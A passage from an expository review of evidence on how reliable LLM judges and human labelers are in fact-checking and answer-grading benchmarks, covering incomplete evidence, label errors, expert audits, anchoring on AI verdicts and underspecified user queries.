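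A judge given poor evidence can do worse than one given none. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt for 63 AVeriTeC claims and varied only the evidence. It was right on 51 claims (81%) with no evidence, 24 (38%) with passages from a simple keyword search, and 55 (87%) with the fact-checkers' own evidence. On 55 climate claims from social media, the differences were much smaller, with accuracy of 69%, 60% and 71% respectively.

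Some of the 39 verdicts that counted as wrong after the keyword search may have been reasonable. If the search returned nothing useful, "not enough evidence" is a fair verdict on those passages, even though it doesn't match the label that fact-checkers chose using better passages. That would be the same kind of information mismatch as in the 200-answer example. It would also help explain why the same model did better with no passages, if it then answered from memory.

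Blind judges scored near chance on LLM-AggreFact but well on these 63 claims, partly because the tasks differ. A model may remember whether a politician's statement was false, but it can't remember whether a document supports a sentence unless it has seen that document. Memory is legitimate evidence, though possibly outdated, when the task is to decide whether a claim is true. But when the judge is supposed to check an answer against its source, a correct verdict from memory doesn't show that it checked anything, and high agreement with labelers will overstate how well it checks sources.

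### When a judge trusts a record over the texts

A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by relying too heavily on what it has received. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied this with RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. New RFCs can replace old ones. For example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 as the specification for email transfer. An answer that cites the old document for a date after the replacement is wrong, even if it describes that document accurately.

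The researchers chose 48 such replacements and, for each one, wrote an answer that cited the old document. Four judges received the answer and the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The abstracts contained no sentence announcing the replacement. In some runs the judges also received a line from a record of which documents were still in force. When the record was correct, every judge caught at least 47 of the 48 errors, though a simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48.

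Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught. An error counted as caught only if the judge said the document had been replaced.

| Judge | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labeled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
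|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with the texts alone, and most of the misses came with no comment. The same thing happened when the researchers deleted a different random half, and even when the record stated only that it listed no replacement, which was true.

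The judges had some reason to trust the line, because the prompt presented it as the result of a record lookup and gave no hint of gaps. Judges that didn't mention the conflict hadn't always missed it. When the researchers added an option to report that the record and the texts disagreed, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 errors. The other judges used it three times at most.

A warning helped three judges recover most of the catches they had lost, but it also brought back mistakes that the record had prevented. The researchers had included 48 correct answers citing documents that a newer RFC had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly called eight of these documents replaced when it had only the texts, none when it had the record, and eight again when it had the record and a warning. Gemini went from six to none and back to six. These judges seem to have switched from trusting the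 record to trusting the texts, without weighing one against the other. The deletions covered only 36 different replacements, and the judges had abstracts, not full documents, so the results don't support a ranking of the four models.

Judges sometimes disregard information in the prompt. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in reference answers that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training. Across four question-answering datasets, even strong judges often failed to grade by the reference, although their instructions required it. One possible explanation is that a familiar fact is harder to override than a tentative inference. An official-looking line may therefore be enough to override a judge's inference from two abstracts that one RFC replaced another. No experiment here tests this explanation directly.

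The reference summary and the incomplete record can both mislead the judge even when everything in them is accurate, because the judge draws conclusions from what they leave out. A fact missing from the summary looks invented, and a replacement missing from the record looks as if it never happened. More information helps when it contains the passage that decides the question and the judge can find it. A substitute for the source helps only when it is complete enough for the judge to draw a sound conclusion from an omission, such as a reference answer to a question with one right answer or a record that lists every replacement.

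## Expert labelers who had less evidence than the AI checker

In the experiments above, judges lacked material that labelers had read. Sometimes labelers have less evidence than the judge, which is harder to notice because developers treat labelers' verdicts as the standard. If a judge finds a paper that the labeler missed and correctly disagrees with the labeler as a result, its verdict counts as an error.

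*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in deep research reports, which are long documents with citations that AI agents write after searching the web. One report can contain hundreds of checkable claims, and a hard claim can take hours to check. The labelers were PhD students in five fields, including control theory and public health, and each had published at least one first-author paper in their area. Each student wrote six research questions about that area, then chose the three resulting AI reports they felt most confident checking.

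The researchers picked 40 claims from each report, favoring those that mattered most to its conclusions and those an automatic check had flagged as doubtful. The experts labeled each sentence supported, inconclusive or contradictory. They had to judge each one against the scientific literature as a whole, not just the sources the report cited. A sentence failed if any part of it was bad.

### Hidden claims with known answers

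The usual way to check labelers is to see whether they agree, but this works badly when few people know the subject. In a pilot, second labelers from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first. Huang and colleagues therefore mixed in claims whose answers they already knew, without telling the experts which ones.

To make a false claim, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and put an error into it. In one sentence, they swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance. In another, they changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in every 300. A third listed persistence among several factors associated with better listening scores, and they changed it to the primary factor. This method takes little expertise, because the researchers only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong. For true claims, they chose narrow statements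 with a citation, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person checked each one against the cited source.

The researchers planned for these hidden claims to make up a quarter of the items, with four false claims for each true one. The final test set has 621 claims, of which 143 are hidden claims, 120 of them false. The experts knew that the batches included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims, the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers.

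Without AI help, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They would have scored 84% by rejecting every claim, because 84% of the claims were false. Most of their errors must therefore have been false claims that they accepted.

Missing evidence may not explain all of these mistakes. The pilot also showed that attention fades over a long session, and an expert with the right paper open can still overlook a changed number. Whether the expert lacked the evidence or overlooked the number, an AI checker that catches the change is marked wrong.

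### How Audit-then-Score works

In an ordinary benchmark, the labels are fixed and every disagreement with them is an error. Huang and colleagues propose a procedure called Audit-then-Score, in which a checker can challenge a label before it receives a score:

1. The checker grades every claim in the current benchmark, which stores a verdict and a written rationale for each one.
2. Wherever it disagrees with the stored verdict, it must submit its own verdict with supporting evidence.
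3. An auditor, who may be a human expert or another AI model, compares the two rationales. If the checker's is stronger, its verdict and rationale replace the stored ones. Otherwise the label stays.
4. The researchers score the checker against the updated labels.

The experts' unaided verdicts formed the first version of the benchmark. The same experts then audited three checkers, starting with SmolAgents, a general-purpose web agent running on GPT-4.1. The other two were versions of the researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, running first on GPT-4.1 and then on GPT-5. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, summarizes them, and asks detailed follow-up questions about each document.

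The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, to about 86% after the second, and to 90.9% after the third. The three audits together took less time than the unaided round, which accounted for 65.5% of the experts' time, because the number of claims that needed attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247, then 182.

Under this scoring rule, an audit can raise a checker's score but not lower it, because every accepted revision adopts that checker's own verdict. If a checker agrees with the old labels on A of N claims and the auditor accepts K of its challenges, its score rises from A/N to (A + K)/N. How trustworthy the score is therefore depends on how willing the auditor is to reject bad challenges.

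This matters for the published ranking of checkers. DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1 scored 83.4% on the final labels, and the best competitor, GPT-Researcher, scored 69.1%. But experts had revised those labels over two rounds in which they saw DeepFact-Eval's rationales, and GPT-Researcher was not used to challenge any labels. Some of the 14-point gap may come from this advantage. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to a checker's style of reasoning or search habits. They plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

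### Whether the checker informed the experts or persuaded them

A fluent rationale might win an audit by sounding convincing. If so, the revised labels would agree better with the checker without being any more accurate. The hidden claims make it possible to test this, because their answers don't depend on what the auditor finds convincing. Huang and colleagues published a breakdown in percentages that match the first audit. Converted to counts, it looks like this:

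| Expert's first verdict | Checker's verdict | Hidden claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | | 143 | 115 |

The checker was right on 104 of the 143 claims, or 73%. The experts would have scored the same if they had simply adopted its verdicts, but they reached 80%. They accepted most of its good corrections and rejected 19 of its 23 wrong verdicts, which is good evidence that they were weighing the rationales. The setup probably helped, because the experts had committed to a verdict before they saw any checker's, they did not know how good each checker was, and the instructions warned them that both their own labels and the AI's contained mistakes.

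A further experiment also suggests that evidence accounted for much of the result. When AI models served as the auditors, a strong model auditing a weak one did about as well as a weak model auditing a strong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does.

The audit corrected none of the 16 claims that both the expert and the checker got wrong. Audit-then-Score sends only disagreements to the auditor, so when the expert and the checker make the same mistake, nobody reviews it until a better checker disagrees with the expert. This false agreement affected 11% of the hidden claims in this round.

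The later rounds are harder to interpret. As checkers improve, an expert who defers to them scores nearly as well as one who audits carefully, so the final 90.9% accuracy doesn't show that the experts were still resisting wrong verdicts. Because a large share of the claims were false, an expert who became more suspicious after reading several critical rationales would also have raised their overall accuracy without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. The experts also saw the same claims up to four times, and the study had no comparison group that took a second look without a checker's help, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

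The planted errors are also easier to settle than many real disputes. Checking a source can show whether a figure is one in 300 or one in 1,000. But one of the real reports called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to a scheduling problem, and judging that claim requires knowledge of a whole field. A well-written but mistaken rationale could more easily persuade an expert about a claim like that, and there is no known answer to check the expert's verdict against. About a month later, the experts repeated 92.7% of their verdicts on the ordinary claims, but they could see all the checkers' verdicts and rationales, so experts whom a checker had wrongly persuaded would probably have been just as consistent.

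Other experiments show that an AI checker can persuade people even when it is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people recruited online to fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. Different groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. When its verdict was right, seeing only its search results and quoted evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When its verdict was wrong, the same material did not reduce accuracy, which was 61.5% without it and 64.0% with it. People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when it was right, but did significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong.

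Two other studies had similar results. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 non-experts used the underlying evidence less often when they also had a written explanation from the AI. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely more on AI answers and catch fewer of the errors in them.

The auditors in *DeepFact* received verdicts with reasoning, which is the riskier kind of help. Yet a wrong checker rarely misled them in the first audit, perhaps because they were specialists and their task was to compare two rationales. Showing auditors the competing evidence without either verdict would test this directly.

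### Labels that hold only for one source

Older fact-checking datasets have a related problem. Many of their labels record whether a particular source supports a claim, but a checker that searches more widely judges the claim against other sources too.

In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) broke AI-written biographies into short statements, each with one piece of information, and defined the score as the share of statements supported by a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia. They tied the score to a source because sources can conflict, so they did not treat "supported" as a synonym for "true".

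Biographies from PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. The researchers examined 30 of its statements that were labeled unsupported. For seven, the evidence against the statement came from the whole Wikipedia page, often because the page didn't mention something it would be expected to mention. One of these was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. A judge that searched the web might find a news story about his donations and call the statement supported, which would contradict a label that is correct by the labelers' definition. Another three of the 30 were labeling mistakes. In one, Wikipedia confirmed that a man had worked for a newspaper, but on the newspaper's page rather than his own.

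The labels in SciFact, a collection of 1,409 scientific claims, rely on an even smaller source, the abstract of a cited paper. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, took the claims from sentences that cite other papers, and labelers decided whether the abstract supported or refuted each one. Labelers who independently graded the same claim-abstract pairs agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75. The researchers warned that deciding whether a scientific claim is true overall would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

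Huang and colleagues tested DeepFact-Eval on 188 of these claims and let it search the wider literature. It disagreed with 29 of the labels, so its accuracy appeared to be 84.6%. When experts examined the disagreements, they found that the abstract did not justify the label in 12 of them. For example, SciFact's label was "supports" for the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer". The study described in the abstract found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it reported that a rare mutation was more frequent in patients (0.7%) than in other women (0.4%). DeepFact-Eval called the claim false because other research shows that such mutations raise the risk.

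In another case, the label fits the abstract, but the checker relied on later research. The claim was that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study that SciFact used had found no increase. The checker rejected the claim because newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Those studies don't clearly refute the claim, since they include conditions such as high blood pressure as well as serious events.

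For the 17 disagreements where the abstract did fit the label, experts compared the two rationales without knowing which was the checker's. They preferred SciFact's in six cases and the checker's in four, and were not confident enough to decide the other seven. Huang and colleagues estimate from this that the checker's real accuracy was 94.7%. The estimate counts the checker as right in all 12 cases where the abstract didn't fit the label, and assumes that experts would have preferred its rationale at the same rate in the undecided cases as in the decided ones. But a poorly supported label can still be correct. If the checker is counted as right in only the four disagreements where experts preferred its rationale, its accuracy is 86.7%. Adding the 12 brings it to 93.1%.

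### Labels that experts gave in two or three minutes

For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) had specialists write questions and AI systems answer them, then asked the same specialists to grade the answers sentence by sentence. To decide whether a sentence was correct, the specialists could use their own expertise, the evidence the system had supplied, and "minimal browsing". They were asked to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

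Huang and colleagues took 100 sentences that the specialists had called definitely correct and 100 they had called definitely incorrect. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels, which would normally suggest that it is a very poor checker. Fourteen of those 90 sentences were not factual claims, such as a suggestion that the user narrow down the question. The researchers drew 30 of the other 76 at random and gave them to experts who could use search engines and AI tools but saw neither the original label nor the checker's verdict. The experts sided with the checker on 28 of the 30. One of the disputed sentences, written by an AI system, defined an in-memory database as one that does not keep data on disk. The specialists had labeled it "correct", although many such databases do save data to disk.

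If the same proportion held for all 76, about 71 of the checker's 90 apparent errors would be correct verdicts. However, the new experts' AI tools may have shared sources or mistakes with the checker, and ExpertQA doesn't record why the first specialist decided otherwise. Half of the sample also consists of sentences labeled definitely incorrect, which isn't typical of ExpertQA, so the result doesn't give an error rate for the whole collection.

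An earlier check of ExpertQA was more favorable to its labels. Malaviya and colleagues reviewed the labels for 120 questions in engineering and medicine, two fields they knew well, and agreed with more than 85% of most kinds of label. But they recorded whether they agreed with an existing label, which is easier than reaching a verdict independently. They also reviewed a general sample, whereas the checker had disputed all of the 30 sentences.

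A simple formula shows how label errors affect a checker's score. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the checker is right with probability a, the label is wrong with probability e, and the two kinds of error are independent. The checker then matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 5% of labels are wrong, a checker that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right 77% of the time, and wrong labels will cause about one in six of its disagreements with the labels. A checker that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right 90.5% of the time, and wrong labels will cause half of its disagreements. As checkers improve, a larger share of their apparent errors are correct verdicts, even if the labels are just as accurate.

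Reviewing only the disagreements creates the opposite bias because, as in Audit-then-Score, it can only raise the checker's score. To measure accuracy properly, reviewers would also need to examine a sample of items on which the checker and the label agree.

### A reference answer with the wrong day

Labelers can also go wrong because their answer key is faulty. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from LoCoMo, a widely used set of questions about long, AI-generated conversations. One question is when a character called Melanie ran a charity race. In the conversation, Melanie says she ran it "last Saturday". The model under test answered the Saturday before May 25, 2023, but the reference answer was the Sunday before that date.

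Two labelers followed the reference and marked the answer wrong. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, relied on the conversation and marked the answer correct, with a note that the reference gave a different day. The tests with swapped reference answers, described earlier, counted such departures from the reference as failures, but this one led to the right verdict.

On Li and colleagues' measure of agreement, the two labelers scored 0.903 with each other, and the judge scored 0.801 with one and 0.820 with the other. The charity race raised the labelers' agreement with each other and lowered the judge's agreement with both, although only the judge got it right. Li and colleagues present the case as evidence that their judge is reliable, but one chosen example cannot show how much of the gap between the judge and the labelers comes from faulty references.

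Errors in LoCoMo's answer key are common enough to matter. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites an audit by Penfield Labs that found errors in 99 of 1,540 reference answers (6.4%). For *LazyMem* (2026), three expert labelers found faulty reference answers for 19 of 314 questions (about 6%), including wrong dates and wrong people. *Mnemosyne* (2025), which describes a memory system of the same name, reports that a rereading of some of the system's answers that an AI judge had marked wrong found several that were valid and often more accurate than the reference. In those cases the judge had apparently followed the faulty key, as Li and colleagues' labelers did.

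A judge that departs from the answer key may also be wrong. In the Penfield Labs audit, an AI judge accepted 62.81% of answers that the auditors had deliberately made wrong. When a judge accepts an answer that conflicts with the key, the key may be wrong or the judge may be too lenient, and someone has to read the conversation to find out which.

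## Labelers who saw the judge's verdict before giving their own

Labelers who see a judge's verdict before giving their own can be a poor check on the judge, even when they have all the evidence they need. Their labels are partly a reaction to the verdict, so high agreement may only mean that they deferred to the judge.

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a large comparison of labeling with and without a visible verdict. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets yearly tasks for search researchers. In one 2024 task, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), systems searched a collection of passages and wrote answers that cited them. The paper compares NIST's labelers with GPT-4o as graders of those citations, using answers from 45 submissions on 36 topics.

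Each grader read a sentence from an answer and the first passage it cited, then decided whether the passage supported all of the sentence (full support), some of it (partial support) or none of it (no support). On 22 topics, the labelers saw the same sentence and passage as GPT-4o but not its label. On the other 14, they also saw GPT-4o's label, without an explanation, and could keep or change it. The table shows how often the labelers agreed with GPT-4o. The last four rows are calculated from the published results.

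| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence–passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact agreement | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Agreement when GPT-4o chose "full" | 66% | 76% |
| Agreement when GPT-4o chose "partial" | 33% | 59% |
| Agreement when GPT-4o chose "none" | 76% | 84% |

### Anchoring or corrected slips

One explanation for the increase is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If labelers are anchoring, they will adopt GPT-4o's label whether it is right or wrong, especially in borderline cases. Agreement would then rise without the labels becoming more accurate.

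Alternatively, the displayed label may help labelers catch their mistakes. A labeler who is about to choose "none" sees that GPT-4o chose "full", rereads the passage and finds the sentence they had missed. If so, labelers should adopt GPT-4o's label mainly when it is right, and their accuracy should rise along with their agreement with GPT-4o.

Labelers made mistakes. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a longer version of the study, includes examples from a topic about Taylor Swift's relationships. One answer said that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages as 19, but the labeler chose "none". Another labeler chose "full" for a sentence about Harry Styles that the passage did not support. Thakur and colleagues suspect that labelers sometimes relied on what they already knew about a topic. GPT-4o also made mistakes, sometimes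 overlooking the end of a sentence or choosing "partial" when a passage was only on the same theme.

Both explanations predict higher agreement, so the rise from 56% to 72% is not evidence for one over the other. Some of the rise may also be due to the topics, because no topic appeared in both conditions and the 14 where labelers saw the verdict may have been easier. Labelers still overruled GPT-4o on 28% of pairs, so they weren't simply accepting its verdicts. They chose "none" where GPT-4o had chosen "full" on 6.3% of pairs, about the same as the 5.9% when they labeled from scratch. Thakur and colleagues take this to mean that labelers still rejected GPT-4o's obvious mistakes.

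### What an independent reviewer could settle

To find out which label was right, Thakur and colleagues randomly sampled about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 pairs in all, and had another person grade them from scratch. On topics that NIST's labelers had graded from scratch, this reviewer matched GPT-4o on 51% of pairs and the labeler on 31%. On topics where the labelers had seen GPT-4o's label, the figures were 52% and 37%. The paper concludes that AI judges can be a reliable alternative for this task.

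The result shows that many disagreements were not due to errors by GPT-4o. However, there was only one reviewer, who was apparently more lenient than the labelers. The reviewer chose "full" for half the pairs, while the labelers had chosen "none" for 47%. GPT-4o had given the higher label in about 70% of all disagreements, so a lenient reviewer would tend to agree with it even if the labelers had read every passage carefully. A second AI model, Llama 3.1 405B, favored GPT-4o's labels even more strongly, but the two models may have similar tendencies. For example, both chose "partial" for about half the pairs.

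The sample contains only disagreements, so it also leaves out the cases that matter most for anchoring, where a labeler adopted a wrong label from GPT-4o.

Combining the reviewer's verdicts with the agreement rates gives some indirect evidence. The table estimates what happened in every 100 pairs.

| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler and GPT-4o agree | 56 | 72 |
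| They disagree, and the reviewer matches GPT-4o | 22 | 15 |
| They disagree, and the reviewer matches the labeler | 14 | 10 |
| They disagree, and the reviewer matches neither | 8 | 3 |

Labelers who saw GPT-4o's label seem to have given up some good verdicts along with bad ones, so both explanations are probably partly right. If seeing the label had only helped them correct slips, all 16 extra agreements would have come from pairs where the reviewer sided with GPT-4o, and the number of those pairs would have fallen from 22 to about 6. It fell only to 15, and the number of pairs where the reviewer sided with the labeler also fell. This estimate is only suggestive, because it assumes that the two sets of topics were equally difficult and relies on one reviewer's standard.

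### Agreement on items and agreement on rankings

GPT-4o and the labelers agreed much better about which systems were best than about individual sentences. Thakur and colleagues scored each system by giving a citation 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and 0 for none, then compared the two rankings of systems with Kendall's tau. This statistic considers every possible pair of systems:

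τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. All the published values for whole systems were above 0.79, so the labelers and GPT-4o ordered about nine out of ten pairs of systems the same way.

A judge can rank systems well and still be wrong about how good they are. Across the pairs graded from scratch, GPT-4o's labels average 0.64 points and the labelers' average 0.53. If a judge raises every system's score by the same amount, their order doesn't change, and random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of sentences. A team could therefore use GPT-4o's grades to choose between two systems, but not to report what share of its citations are sound.

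Showing labelers the judge's verdict did not improve agreement on rankings. On the precision score, tau was 0.88 when labelers worked from scratch and 0.79 when they saw the verdict, although agreement on single pairs was 16 points higher when they saw it. The most likely reason is that averages over 14 topics are noisier than averages over 22.

### Experiments with a comparison group

Other researchers have compared people who saw an AI's answer with people who graded the same items without seeing it, so differences in topic don't affect the comparison.

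For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 people online for a preregistered experiment. The main task was to label 200 quotations from discussions in New York about health and Covid-19 vaccination, using a list of 20 themes. Five people labeled each quotation in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Without suggestions, people chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. Groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions were displayed.

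The researchers then graded GPT-4 against each set of human labels, as a developer would. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but its average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its text suggestions. A Llama model's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn about the discussions, with the theme "basing decisions on data" going from 4 quotations to 19.

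These effects are large, and they show that a model's measured performance can rise by 0.32 simply because the labelers saw its answers first. They don't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. The task was subjective and had no answer key, and with 20 themes to consider, people working alone may have missed some that applied. The labelers were also crowdworkers, and trained labelers might have been less easily influenced.

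*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy directly, using questions with known answers. The researchers chose 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the questions reserved for testing, people were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with it, while GPT-5-mini alone scored 37.7%. When GPT-5-mini was right, the help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. On average, the suggestions did not lower accuracy, but they did little to help people catch the AI's mistakes.

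In fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, seeing a wrong verdict alone lowered people's accuracy slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. When the wrong verdict came with a confidence score, the drop was significant. The bare label in the TREC study may therefore have influenced labelers less than some other displays would have.

### Asking labelers to agree or disagree

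Some researchers go further than TREC and ask labelers only whether they accept the judge's verdict. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this in a test of small AI models that inspect photographs of industrial products for defects. The judge, GPT-5, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, comprehensiveness, relevance and style, then gave an overall score. Five experts reviewed 370 scored answers. For each, they saw the reference answer, the model's answer, and GPT-5's scores and explanation. They marked "y" if they agreed with the scoring, or "n" with a reason if they didn't. They agreed with GPT-5's scoring of 93.8% of the answers.

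To avoid anchoring, Arunan and colleagues considered having the experts score the answers without seeing GPT-5's scores. They decided against it because they thought giving five related scores to hundreds of similar answers would be too tiring, and a smaller sample wouldn't allow a meaningful comparison. As a precaution, they chose experts who had not helped write the questions and reference answers. This prevents experts from defending their own earlier work, but it doesn't stop them from anchoring on GPT-5's scores.

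The method is also lenient, like the earlier check of ExpertQA's labels. In a published example, an inspection model correctly described a chipped bottle rim but left out where the chip was, and GPT-5 gave the description 4 out of 5. An expert who would have given a 3 or a 5 when working alone could still accept that 4 as reasonable. The 93.8% is the share of scores that experts found acceptable after reading an argument for them, so it isn't comparable with agreement between independent graders.

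*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a project in which AI models wrote more than a million encyclopedia articles from memory, used a similar check. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, judged whether Wikipedia supported each claim, refuted it, or had too little information to decide. One person then saw 99 claims with the evidence and the judge's verdict, and either agreed or chose a different verdict. The person agreed with the judge on 87.9% of claims overall and on 81.8% of those the judge had called refuted, the lowest rate for any verdict.

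Saeed and Razniewski describe this as an audit of the judge and argue that the judge's errors largely cancel out. But the sample contained 33 claims with each verdict, while only about 1% of claims in the main results were refuted, so errors that cancel in the sample may not cancel in the full collection. The published figures also conflict. They show the reviewer agreeing with 27 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts but calling only 24 claims refuted in total.

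In both projects, disagreeing took more work than agreeing because the reviewer had to give a reason or choose another verdict. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of such extra work in a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected significantly fewer figures and missed more errors, but it also rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was no worse.

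The kind of error made a much larger difference. People caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that were wrong under the rules for what counts as an emission. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect. Everyone saw AI figures, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done without them. But it suggests that reviewers are least reliable when checking a verdict requires understanding the grading rules.

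### The case against verifying a judge, and the case for assistance

Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, argues in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that people should not verify a judge's output. Her main reason is anchoring, which tends to get worse when reviewers are overworked or short of time. Developers can compound the problem by adding the reviewers' corrections to the judge's prompt as examples. If the reviewers mostly approved the judge's verdicts, those examples will include the judge's own mistakes, marked as correct by humans.

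Dietz doesn't consider unaided labeling a good alternative, because it is difficult to give a long answer a single score under a complicated rubric, and people overlook things and change their criteria as they grade. Dietz proposes that experts decide, without first seeing a verdict, which pieces of information a good answer must contain, and that an AI model then check large numbers of answers for that information. Someone still has to check that the model recognizes the information correctly.

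The evidence supports Dietz's concern about anchoring, but it doesn't show that reviewers usually agree blindly, since the TREC labelers overruled GPT-4o on more than a quarter of pairs. People who work alone also miss things that an AI can point out. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their speakers, labelers gave their own judgment before they saw the model's output, as the experts did in Audit-then-Score. The model found examples they had overlooked, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" that should have been labeled "vegetarian".

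Saving time is a weaker reason to show labelers AI suggestions. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people took 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found that automatic suggestions saved little time when people marked up the meaning of sentences, though they led people to produce more labels, and more varied ones.

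The best results for assistance come from Jain and colleagues, who let the AI fact-checker decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the other 15%. This arrangement was right 89.3% of the time when people worked unassisted, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence, but not its verdict. In a later round, after the same pool of people had become better at the task, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

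## Comparing answers when the question leaves the user's situation unsaid

In the cases so far, the missing information existed somewhere, such as in the cut part of a passage or in a paper the labeler hadn't found. When people compare chatbot answers, the missing information is often about the user, because the record contains only the question and two answers. Even if the labeler and the judge read the same text, they may still not know who the answer was for.

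In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) call queries that leave the user's situation unsaid underspecified. One of their examples is "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit most people, but not someone with high blood pressure. The researchers had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five collections that developers use to test chatbots. It labeled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as lacking information essential to an answer, with some queries in more than one class.

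### Two answers and two readers

Another query in the paper is "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" Suppose two answers are both accurate. The first explains in plain words that antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them multiplying, often by damaging a cell wall that human cells don't have. The second names the enzymes that penicillin blocks, describes how the wall then weakens, and contrasts this with drugs that bind to the bacterial ribosome.

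The first answer is better for a user who has never studied biology, because the second is full of terms they can't follow, but a medical student would find the second better because the first leaves out the mechanism they wanted. A grader who doesn't know who asked has to assume a particular kind of user, and usually does so without noticing. A nurse grading the answers may picture a colleague, while a language model may default to an average member of the public.

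Suppose a share q of graders picture a beginner, the rest picture a specialist, and all of them judge perfectly for the reader they have in mind. Two graders chosen at random will agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If q is 0.7, they agree 58% of the time, even though neither has made a mistake. Anyone who looks only at the verdicts will think the graders are noisy. Developers who train models on these choices face the same problem.

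### Stating the user's situation

Malaviya and colleagues proposed writing down the missing context. Three AI models classified each query by whether it needed context and, if it did, wrote up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers. For a query requesting a five-day Swiss itinerary, one question was about budget, with the answers "economy", "mid-range" and "luxury". All three models classified 1,881 of the 3,580 queries as needing context. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers for each query described a single, consistent user.

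The researchers compared three pairs of models under three conditions:

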